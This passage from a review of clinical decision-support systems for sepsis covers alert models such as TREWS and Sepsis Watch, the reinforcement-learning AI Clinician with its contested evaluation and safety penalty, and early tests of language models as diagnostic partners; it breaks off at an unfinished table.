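Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about the same product. They studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston that had not fine-tuned the model and were running it silently, so no alert could have influenced what the doctors did. Judged in the usual way, by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and produced about six false alerts for every true one. Because doctors receive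 alerts one at a time during a stay, the researchers also went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. On that test the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

They then simulated a button that mutes further alerts for eight hours, and the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm first, and muting it also silences the later, correct alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the burden on staff. Both groups may be right, since a ward can't work through 24 false alerts for each true one. But muting is about the simplest response a clinician can give to a model, and in this simulation it left the model barely better than chance.

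The four-system study, which is larger, also reported results prediction by prediction. Its AUCs were higher than Tuttle's, at 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Fine-tuning may account for part of the difference. The studies also summarised the hours of a stay differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

These evaluations also depend on doctors' orders, because the definition of sepsis used in both studies includes them. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not be counted as a case. The model could therefore get no credit for identifying her. The alerts in their study were live, so an alert could also have prompted the orders that later made it count as correct. They found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the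 new model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

The definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. Clinicians probably suspect sepsis sooner in a survey about it than they would on a ward. Even so, a good doctor could already have started antibiotics by the time a model sends an alert, even if the alert comes several hours before the official onset.

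### TREWS: an alert that asks for an answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from five years of records at three hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes its introduction at a 285-bed community hospital. TREWS ran only in the emergency department for about four months, while the team adjusted the model and how staff used it, before it spread to the other wards.

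It replaced a rule-based alert that one doctor called "irritating". The old alert prompted her for another lactate test every time she opened the chart, even after she had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

With TREWS, the doctor opens a page that lists the measurements in the model with the patient's values, and stars mark the most important ones. To choose the stars, the software replaces one value at a time with the average for all patients and recalculates the risk. The values that change the risk most get a star. Suppose the risk is 40 per cent. With an average lactate it would be 22 per cent, and with an average heart rate 36 per cent. Lactate changes the risk by 18 points and heart rate by 4, so lactate gets the star. (These numbers are invented.)

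A star points the doctor to a value she can check, such as a lactate result that came from a spoiled sample, but it doesn't show how the model combined the values. Changing one value at a time can also understate the importance of two measurements that move together, because the unchanged one still carries much of the same information.

The doctor then has to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until she knows more. In two years of data from five hospitals, clinicians entered an answer for 89 per cent of 31,591 alerts, and for 73 per cent within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they answered. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one in eight for Epic's first model, because the Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria to the records, whereas here the doctor who had just read the alert decided whether it was right,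 and automation bias could have swayed her.

In the protocol's terms, a confirmation is close to a ratification, and a dismissal is close to a refutation or a rejection. The protocol has no equivalent for a pause, although "I don't know yet" is often the honest reply to a possible case of sepsis. None of the three answers includes a reason, so a doctor who dismisses an alert because the patient's lactate is always high after a seizure cannot give the model that reason.

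Henry and colleagues write that TREWS's method "learns from provider behavior over time to improve sequential predictions", but the paper doesn't explain whether dismissing an alert changes how the model scores the next patient. In learning from provider behavior, TREWS deliberately uses the kind of information that leaked into Epic's first model. The corrections that certainly lasted came from clinicians talking to the developers. Clinicians said they wanted something to verify at the bedside, so the developers made the alert wait until the patient showed a sign of organ trouble.

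That change made TREWS alerts easier to believe, but the delay gave doctors less advance warning. Doctors most need a warning before any sign is visible, which is also when they are least able to check it. When asked what would make them act on an earlier warning, the clinicians mentioned evidence from trials, or having dismissed an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

### What users said about the reasons

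Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood the model, and some thought it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the old alert had. The clinicians did not mind, and did not think knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decision. They had little time to look at extras such as the stars.

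Clinicians trusted TREWS because they had watched it handle different kinds of patients, because a colleague or head of department had recommended it, or because they had seen how the developers validated it. Several mentioned being able to ask the team questions. They thought of TREWS as a second pair of eyes that helped them decide whom to see first. They expected to overrule it when they disagreed because, as an emergency doctor put it, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see."

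The interviews are good evidence of how willing users thought about the system, but weaker evidence about users in general. Clinicians who agreed to be interviewed may have liked it more than those who didn't, and TREWS's developers were among the authors. The interviews also don't show that the clinicians' trust was well placed. Participants in the chest X-ray study didn't want to be misled either, but biased models misled many of them. The trust that TREWS users described is more like a doctor's trust in a new blood test than trust built by discussing reasons.

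### Deaths and prompt replies

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known result for TREWS. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics, which excludes the clearest cases of an alert repeating what clinicians already suspected. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for severity of illness and presentation, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the confirmed group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent.

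Every patient in this comparison had an alert, and the two groups differed in how quickly doctors responded. Nobody assigned patients to the groups at random, although people sometimes call the study a trial, as *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* does. Whatever made doctors respond quickly may therefore also have affected survival.

Patients whose alerts are confirmed quickly can have a lower death rate even if quick confirmation has no effect. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 patients with alerts have an obvious infection and 400 have confusing symptoms. The death rate is 10 per cent in the obvious cases and 20 per cent in the confusing ones, however fast anyone confirms the alert. If doctors confirm 500 obvious cases and 100 confusing ones within three hours, the death rate is 11.7 per cent among those patients and 17.5 per cent among the rest.

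| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 500 | 100 | 50 + 20 = 70 | 11.7% |
| Not confirmed in time | 100 | 300 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 17.5% |

Prompt confirmation appears to lower the death rate by almost six percentage points but in fact has no effect. Statistical adjustment can remove this error if the records show which cases were confusing. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many factors, but the emergency doctor's remark also applies to their statistics. Doctors may act on a patient's colour, or how she answers a question, without recording it. The bias could also make prompt confirmation look less effective than it is, if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

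Staffing is another possible cause. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a team with too many patients may answer alerts late and also give worse care. Roy Adams told Freethink that such features of the environment had little effect on how providers responded. This makes staffing a less likely cause, although a hospital's data would not record every time a team was overstretched.

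Even a perfect adjustment would show only how much difference a prompt reply makes once there is an alert. Before buying the system, a hospital needs to know how the same patients would have done without an alert. Some of the doctors who confirmed within minutes may already have made the diagnosis.

Measuring an alert's effect requires some wards or patients to go without it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. Among those with sepsis, 68 per cent got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, against about 60 per cent without it. This is sound evidence that an alert can modestly speed up treatment, though the trial used a different model from TREWS. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*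 pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 per cent lower where there was an alert system. That figure covers many kinds of alert, so it can't be credited to TREWS or any other single model.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* suggests that TREWS did better than Epic's model largely because clinicians helped to design it. This is plausible, and the delayed alert is an example of their influence. But according to the same article, the systems also differed in their training data, definitions of sepsis and hospital support. Nobody has compared the two on the same patients with and without the clinicians' changes.

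### Sepsis Watch: a nurse between the model and the doctor

Duke University's hospital in North Carolina relied on nurses to pass alerts to doctors, whereas TREWS uses a web page. Duke's system, Sepsis Watch, uses a deep neural network trained on the hospital's own records. The network produces a risk score but doesn't explain it. Nurses from the rapid response team, who usually attend to patients who are suddenly getting worse, watched the scores for the emergency department on a screen. When a patient's risk was high, a nurse telephoned the doctor in charge. The doctor decided whether to treat for sepsis, and the nurse recorded the decision and followed up.

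Sendak and colleagues (2020), who developed and studied the system, argue in "The Human Body Is a Black Box" that this arrangement served the purpose people expect explanations to serve. Doctors have always used treatments and tests they only partly understand. Sendak and colleagues think the opaque model was acceptable because the team had defined the problem with the people who faced it, built relationships with them, left decisions to their professional judgement and kept asking for feedback.

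A phone call is useful because a nurse can review the chart first and, if the doctor asks why she is worried, mention the falling blood pressure. She can also hear hesitation and call back in an hour. The call is a two-way exchange in the ordinary sense, although none of the protocol's four tags would capture it.

However, the nurse gives the doctor her own reading of the chart, and the network may have responded to something else, just as the fluent narratives in the psychosis study could differ from what the classifier had used. If the score is wrong, hearing it from a respected colleague could make the doctor more likely to believe it. A doctor's "no" on the telephone settled the matter for that patient, but it could improve the model only if the developers kept collecting such answers and changed the system. The arrangement also takes nurses' time, which a hospital with fewer nurses might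 not be able to spare.

Sendak and colleagues wrote about their own project, and they describe how trust arose but did not test whether doctors trusted the right alerts. Their account agrees with the TREWS interviews, in which users also based their trust on things other than the individual prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that the published discrimination results for TREWS and Sepsis Watch are generally better than those for Epic's second model, though the studies used different patients.

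### The condition in American law

Since 2016, American law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the software must enable health professionals to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient. Sepsis alerts fit this condition badly. A score alone gives a doctor no basis to review. The starred list in TREWS gives part of one, but the interviewed users said they seldom had time for it. Independent review also becomes less realistic as alerts become more urgent. Software that fails the condition is still allowed, but it falls under the FDA's rules for devices. At least one sepsis tool has taken this route, as Healthcare Innovation's *Could an Effective AI Sepsis Tool Soon Be Widely Commercially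 Available?* (2024) shows. The law requires only that a professional be able to check the reasons, which is weaker than the requirement in the intelligibility axioms that somebody has understood them.

### SepsisLab: a model that names the missing test

All three systems give the doctor a final answer to accept or reject. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, began by asking clinicians why they had given up on a sepsis model in their own record system. They concluded that the help came at the wrong stage, because a doctor who suspects sepsis is still gathering facts and weighing other diagnoses and has little use for a competing final answer.

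Their prototype, SepsisLab, predicts how a patient's risk will change over the next hours and shows how uncertain the prediction is. It also recommends the laboratory test that would reduce that uncertainty most. For example, the predicted risk might lie between 20 and 70 per cent. If a lactate test would probably narrow that range to 20 points and a liver test would barely change it, the software suggests the lactate test. The doctor can order that test, ignore the suggestion or order something else, and the software uses any result to update the prediction.

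This lets the clinician respond to the model in a way the other systems don't. She can supply a missing fact without having to judge the model's answer, and that fact is useful to her whether or not she trusts the software. Her correction still applies only to a single case. Six clinicians tried the prototype and responded well, but they weren't using it to treat patients, so nobody knows whether the suggested tests would lead to faster or better treatment.

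If a hospital did adopt such a system, its developers would have to watch for a new form of leakage. In older records, a lactate order meant that a doctor was worried, but once software recommends the test, the order may mean only that its prediction was uncertain. A model trained on the older records would raise the patient's risk score because of a test that another model, or an earlier version of itself, had recommended.

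## Sepsis treatment: a model that recommends fluid and drug doses

A doctor treating sepsis has to decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment can starve the organs of blood. Too much fluid accumulates in the body and harms the organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. The traditional approach, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* outlines, is to give fluid until it stops helping, and then a vasopressor if mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries) is still below about 65 mmHg. Doctors increasingly doubt that one target suits everyone, and they still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

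Because of this disagreement, experts can't supply reliable labels for a model to learn from. A pathologist could tell PEIRS the right comment, but no specialist can say with confidence what dose was right for a particular patient. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, the AI Clinician, that used patients' survival instead. It relies on reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions that leads to the best long-term result. Programs that learn this way normally improve by trial and error, but it would be unethical to let one experiment on patients, so the AI Clinician learned from doses that doctors had already given.

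### From patient records to doses

The developers trained the model on 80 per cent of 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital.

1. The program divides up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour periods and describes each period by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the periods into 750 groups of similar ones, called states. Death and discharge are two further states, at which a patient's sequence ends.
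3. The treatment in each period becomes one of 25 actions, made up of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. The lowest level is none. To set the other four, the developers ranked all the doses that doctors gave from smallest to largest and split them into four groups with equal numbers of doses.
4. The program counts how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. It ignores any transition that occurred fewer than five times.
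5. A patient who survives for 90 days earns a reward of +100, and one who dies earns −100.
6. For each state, the program finds the action with the highest expected reward.

To score the doctors' own decisions, the developers replayed patients' records and updated the value *Q* of each action *a* in each state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the patient's next state and treatment. The learning rate *α* sets the size of each adjustment. The discount factor *γ*, which was 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose an action has a value of 20, *α* is 0.1, and the patient survives to reach a state and treatment worth 40, with no immediate reward. The new estimate is 0.99 × 40, or 39.6, so the value rises by a tenth of the difference, to 21.96. Over many patients, good outcomes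 at the end of a stay raise the values of the treatments that preceded them.

The program uses the transition counts from step 4 to find better treatments. An action's value is the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by how likely each one is. In this invented example, a patient either improves to a state worth 60 or deteriorates to one worth −20.

| Action | Improves | Deteriorates | Value |
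|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of fluid, no vasopressor | 50% | 50% | 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 |
| A little fluid, low-dose vasopressor | 70% | 30% | 0.99 × 36 = 35.6 |

The program would recommend the second action. That choice changes the value of the present state, which changes the values of actions that lead to it. The program therefore repeats the calculation until its recommendations stop changing. The resulting list of one action per state is called a policy.

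### A result that looks too good

The developers built 500 versions from different groupings of the data and kept the one that scored best, by a cautious estimate, on the MIMIC-III patients they had set aside. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, while the doctors gave them 17 per cent of the time. Patients whose actual doses came closest to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate.

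These values are easier to judge as death rates. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough conversion:

value ≈ *γ*^*T* × (100 − 200*m*)

where *T* is the average number of periods in a stay and *m* the death rate. With 14 periods, about the average in MIMIC-III, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17 per cent. That is close to the 16.4 per cent of test patients who actually died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to between 1 and 2 per cent. Even without the discount it would be 8 per cent, half the real figure. The 2018 paper itself notes that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed. It seems much more likely that the estimate was wrong than that different doses of two old treatments would save most of the patients who die.

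### Why past records could not settle it

Nobody had treated the test patients as the AI Clinician recommended, so the developers had to estimate what would have happened. They used importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy advises. A patient's weight is the product, over all the periods in her stay, of

probability that the policy chooses the actual treatment ÷ probability that doctors choose it

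If the policy would never have chosen one of a patient's treatments, that patient's weight in the calculation is zero. Longer stays involve more decisions, so almost no patients with long stays count towards the result. If doctors and the policy agree 60 per cent of the time, they agree on 13 decisions in a row for only about one patient in 770.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the problem with a policy of similar design, trained on the same database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had any weight, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 periods compared with 13 for patients in general. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had any weight. In testing their policy, the AI Clinician's developers let it choose something other than its recommendation 1 per cent of the time, so that no weight was exactly zero. But if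 that 1 per cent is spread evenly over 24 other actions, each is more than 2,000 times less likely than the recommended one, so a single disagreement between doctor and policy still removes nearly all of a patient's influence on the result.

In the original paper's graphs, a policy of giving no fluid and no vasopressor to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, saw this as a warning sign and wrote that it "does not pass the smell test".

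The developers replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They explained that the no-treatment policy scores well because the method can evaluate it only on patients who received no treatment, and those were the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a good explanation of one false result, and it shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to do nothing. But it also means that the method used to score the AI Clinician can rank a very bad policy above the doctors because of which patients it counts.

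The low death rate among patients who received the recommended doses is no better as evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own policy and got the same U-shaped curve, with fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were small and sicker patients receive larger doses, so the patients far from the recommendation were mainly the sickest, who die more often. Another weakness, which appears in the developers' reply, is that their graph averaged the gap over a whole stay, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

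The developers of the AI Clinician and their critics agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Three of the developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, helped write the 2018 critique of evaluation methods. They also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which advises using reinforcement learning to refine existing practice rather than to discover new treatments. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, the developers describe the system as a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

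### Doses that looked unsafe

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system to see what it would recommend for individual patients. In the case they published, a patient's mean arterial pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour stretch, and their version recommended no treatment. They blamed the reward, which depended only on eventual survival, so the program never learned to correct low blood pressure. They also warned that a program could learn to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four hours, the summary of that period may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and a program could learn the wrong lesson from enough such records.

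The developers objected that this was a different model. Jeter and colleagues had used one-hour periods and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so the decision whether to start treatment at all was left out. The developers added that one selected patient proved little, and that this patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours. These objections are fair. The example shows that a system of this type can make such a recommendation, but it does not show how often the AI Clinician did.

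The developers said their main safeguard was to restrict recommendations to treatments that doctors had used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of doctors' decisions matched the recommended action. In the other 237, nearly a third, the match was 5 per cent or less, and past records provide the least evidence about such rare choices. Gottesman and colleagues found that their own policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program rated an almost untried alternative more highly. The developers of the AI Clinician accepted that four-hour periods were coarse and that their first model might have learned some wrong decisions.

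### What a doctor could not tell it

Some of what a doctor knows about a patient never reaches the record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which hospital computers don't measure. Software may recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. In the AI Clinician's published design, she can't enter what she sees. She can give a different dose, but four hours later the program will again assign the patient to one of 750 states and look up the same recommendation, which she'll have to refuse again if her reason still holds.

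Missing information also distorts what the program learns. The 2019 guidelines point out that very sick patients may receive fluids earlier and still do worse, so early fluid can look harmful if the program lacks data on how sick they were. A similar gap in the pneumonia data made asthma look protective.

A separate problem is that the reward depends only on whether a patient is alive after 90 days. It is +100 both for a patient who leaves hospital in good health and for one who leaves needing dialysis for life. Suppose an 80-year-old man has told his doctor he would accept a higher risk of dying to avoid lifelong dialysis. The doctor can take that into account, but the AI Clinician can't. The developers recognised that treatment doesn't always aim at survival, and for that reason they excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment.

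Choosing the goal takes medical knowledge as well as values. Jeter and colleagues wanted the program to earn some reward for maintaining blood pressure. The developers replied that treatments which improve short-term measurements, including blood pressure and urine output, have sometimes worsened survival, and that experienced doctors warn juniors against "making the numbers look good". The guidelines partly support both positions. They call for clinicians' input on rewards and allow rewards for stable vital signs, but they warn that rewarding blood pressure alone could teach a program to give harmful amounts of vasopressor. This is a disagreement between doctors about how to treat sepsis. Reinforcement learning requires someone to settle it by choosing a number before training starts, and the doctor who later reads the recommendation had no part in that choice.

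### Four hazards and a penalty

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) gave clinicians more say in the model's goal. The team, which included some of the model's original developers, used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that looked clearly dangerous. Two depend on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

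| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | Little or no fluid and no vasopressor | 53.7% |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

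The researchers then changed the reward to subtract 30 points for every hazardous decision in the training records. They found by trial and error that this penalty was large enough to alter the policy. They retrained the system and counted hazardous decisions at 984,269 places in patients' records.

| Who chose the treatment | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions | Compared with doctors |
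|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 6.6% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 11.9% fewer |

This lasting correction changed the model's goal rather than its data, but the improvement was small. The retrained system still recommended nearly 19,000 decisions that its developers had defined as dangerous, because a penalty only lowers an action's score. The program will still recommend leaving low blood pressure untreated if it estimates that doing so improves survival by a wide enough margin. A strict rule could have blocked all four kinds of dangerous decision.

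Festor and colleagues acknowledge that no clear threshold separates safe from unsafe blood pressure, and that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need it high. The doctors' record also raises doubts about how the study defined hazardous decisions. More than half of their decisions about patients with very low pressure counted as hazardous, so either doctors often neglect such patients or the definition leaves out something they could see. The researchers found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill in other respects, so doctors may have tolerated the low pressure deliberately. If so, the system learned from the penalty, in part, to overrule a sound judgement.

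The study also estimated the overall value of each policy, giving the original AI Clinician 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If the rewards were still +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 0 would mean that half the patients died, and 99.5 that almost none did. Only about 19 per cent of the patients in the original MIMIC-III group had died within 90 days. Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The count of hazardous decisions supports the claim about safety, at least by their definitions, but the estimated values are too implausible to support the claim about performance.

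### Moving the doses of 86 doctors

A hospital would need to know how doctors respond to the model's advice, whether or not the advice is good. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) recruited 86 intensive-care doctors (31 senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior) for *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Each doctor read 16 case descriptions on a computer, drawn from a pool of 24 patients, and entered a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for each case.

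Every doctor took part in all four arms of the experiment, with different patients in each. In the baseline arm, the doctor saw only the case. In each of the other three, the doctor also saw one addition: the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a simple explanation listing the variables that mattered most. The researchers measured how far doses moved, up or down, from the baseline doses for the same patient.

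| Additional information | Average shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (*p* = 0.872) | 0.04 (*p* = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.05 (*p* = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (*p* = 0.007) | 0.05 (*p* = 0.002) |

The recommendation changed prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. The measure of shift ignores direction, so two groups of doctors who had seen identical information would still show some shift because doctors prescribe differently. The AI Clinician therefore did not cause all of the 90 mL per hour shift, but the bottom two rows can still be compared fairly.

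Doctors later rated the usefulness of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the explained recommendations. Enthusiasm for AI also did not predict who would follow the advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. This is a problem for the many studies that rely on questionnaires, such as the psychosis study, which asked experts only which format they found easiest to interpret.

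The explanation may have made no difference because the recommendation alone had already persuaded every doctor who could be persuaded, or because the explanation was very basic. Some doctors commented that the variables it listed made no physiological sense. Jeter and colleagues had made a related complaint about the 2018 paper, which called the system's decisions "clinically interpretable". The paper based that claim on a second model, trained to predict when the AI Clinician would recommend each drug, and on a ranking of the variables the second model used. Such a ranking describes the policy as a whole, and the developers conceded that it can't explain why a particular patient should have a particular dose.

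Nagendran and colleagues could measure whether the model's advice changed doctors' doses, but not whether it improved them, because they had no correct doses for comparison. The chest X-ray study did have correct diagnoses. Doctors' doses became more alike when the recommendation was lower than the usual dose and more varied when it was higher. A hospital that bought such a system to make treatment more consistent might therefore make it less consistent for some patients.

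### Taking part of the advice

An average shift also doesn't show how doctors use a recommendation that has two parts. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) presented the AI Clinician's advice through an interface built for clinicians and studied how they responded. As the title indicates, some negotiated instead of accepting or refusing the advice outright. A clinician who negotiates might accept the vasopressor dose but not the fluid dose, or agree with both but wait an hour before acting.

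The intelligibility protocol requires each party to say whether two predictions match, but a pair of doses can match on one drug or fluid and differ on the other. The clinician and the AI Clinician also can't really negotiate, because only the clinician can compromise. If she accepts the vasopressor dose and halves the fluid, the program can't recalculate the best vasopressor dose for a patient getting half the fluid. It recommended the two doses together, so she may end up with a combination that neither she nor the program would have chosen at the outset. Software could fairly easily address this by ranking the remaining options after she rules some out. Gottesman and colleagues suggested in 2018 that doctors should see several possible treatments, each with a level of confidence, and choose among them. They noted that this would also make a policy easier to evaluate, because more patients'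 actual treatments would match one of the listed options.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) measures these partial responses. It places treatments on a two-dimensional grid, and experts score the quality of each cell. The study then classifies each critical-care physician's choice as one the advice mentioned, one next to it on the grid, or something else. It also compares how often physicians chose the best treatment with how often they would have done so by always agreeing with the advice. These measures can detect advice that changes a decision without being followed. The study also supplies the standard that Nagendran and colleagues lacked, but it defines the best treatment as the one the experts rated highest. If a program found a treatment better than current expert practice, this measure would count it as a mistake.

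Doctors may be most willing to take a model's advice where it is hardest to check. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, five clinicians considered a sepsis case. They were sceptical about using AI for the first dose of fluid, for which hospitals have protocols, but more receptive to using it for later fluids and the choice of vasopressor, often only if they trusted the data. Five people are too few for any general conclusion, and the study presents the result only as an illustration. Still, the preference makes sense, because few doctors need help with a decision that a protocol already covers.

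### Testing on patients

The AI Clinician also can't advise on which vasopressor to use. Its developers converted doses of norepinephrine, vasopressin and three other drugs into norepinephrine equivalents and added them up. The policy can therefore recommend more vasopressor, but it can't indicate when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. To learn that, a program would need to choose the dose of each drug separately. With five dose levels for each drug and five for fluid, it would have 125 possible actions instead of 25, and fewer past patients to learn from for each one.

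Only a prospective study, which follows patients from the time the advice is given, can show whether learned policies help. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues described a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician as ongoing. In May 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reviewed the wider field and judged most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment to be retrospective and suitable only for generating hypotheses. It considered decision support appropriate at this stage, but not unsupervised treatment. It also noted that clinical trials have not shown whether generous or restricted fluid is better in early sepsis. That makes it easier to justify randomly assigning patients to doctors with or without the advice, provided the recommended doses stay within the range doctors already use.

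In the AI group of such a trial, doctors would ignore some recommendations and adopt parts of others, so the trial would test a mixture of the program's doses and the doctors' own rather than the policy that scored 84.5. That mixture is the right thing to test for a hospital deciding whether to install the system. But if the trial found no benefit, the developers would not know whether the doses were wrong or the doctors had seldom used them, unless they had recorded what each doctor changed and why.

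## Language models as diagnostic partners

A doctor who saw that a sepsis patient already had too much fluid could not enter this in the AI Clinician, but she could type it to a large language model. To build such a model, developers train a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind.

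Language models seem to allow communication in both directions, from doctor to model and from model to doctor. PEIRS had no field for recording that a patient had forgotten her thyroxine tablets, so the pathologist could not tell it why its comment was wrong. With a language model, the doctor can describe the patient in ordinary prose. The model also replies in prose. It can list several diagnoses with the findings for and against each, and the doctor can ask follow-up questions about any of them. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024) describes prompts that made GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, imitate the steps of clinical reasoning without becoming less accurate. The paper argues that doctors can use the resulting rationale to judge whether an answer is likely to be right.

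When a doctor types a correction, the model's parameters don't change. The software normally sends the model the conversation so far, including the correction, and the model generates a reply to all of it. The correction can influence the reply because it is part of that text, but it is no longer included once the doctor starts a new conversation.

### Twenty X-rays and a database

Mestha, Ashwin Srinivasan and colleagues tried the intelligibility protocol on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. They used 20 chest X-rays from Radiopaedia, an online teaching resource for radiologists, with four images for each of five conditions: pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue, air around the lung, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart.

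No radiologist was available, so a database stood in for one. It held the correct diagnosis for each image and a human expert's report, shortened by another language model. The language model opened each session with a diagnosis and a short report explaining it. A program checked the diagnosis against the one in the database, and a language model judged whether the two reports were consistent. Each reply from the database included its diagnosis and report, and a session had at most ten messages.

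The researchers ran all 20 sessions five times and reported the median counts. They also ran the protocol with two human chemists on the task of planning how to make 20 drug molecules. The table uses Michie's terms as Mestha and colleagues adapted them. A session is strong for one side if that side only ratifies or revises, and ultra-strong if it also revises at least once.

| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays, database | Molecules, first chemist | Molecules, second chemist |
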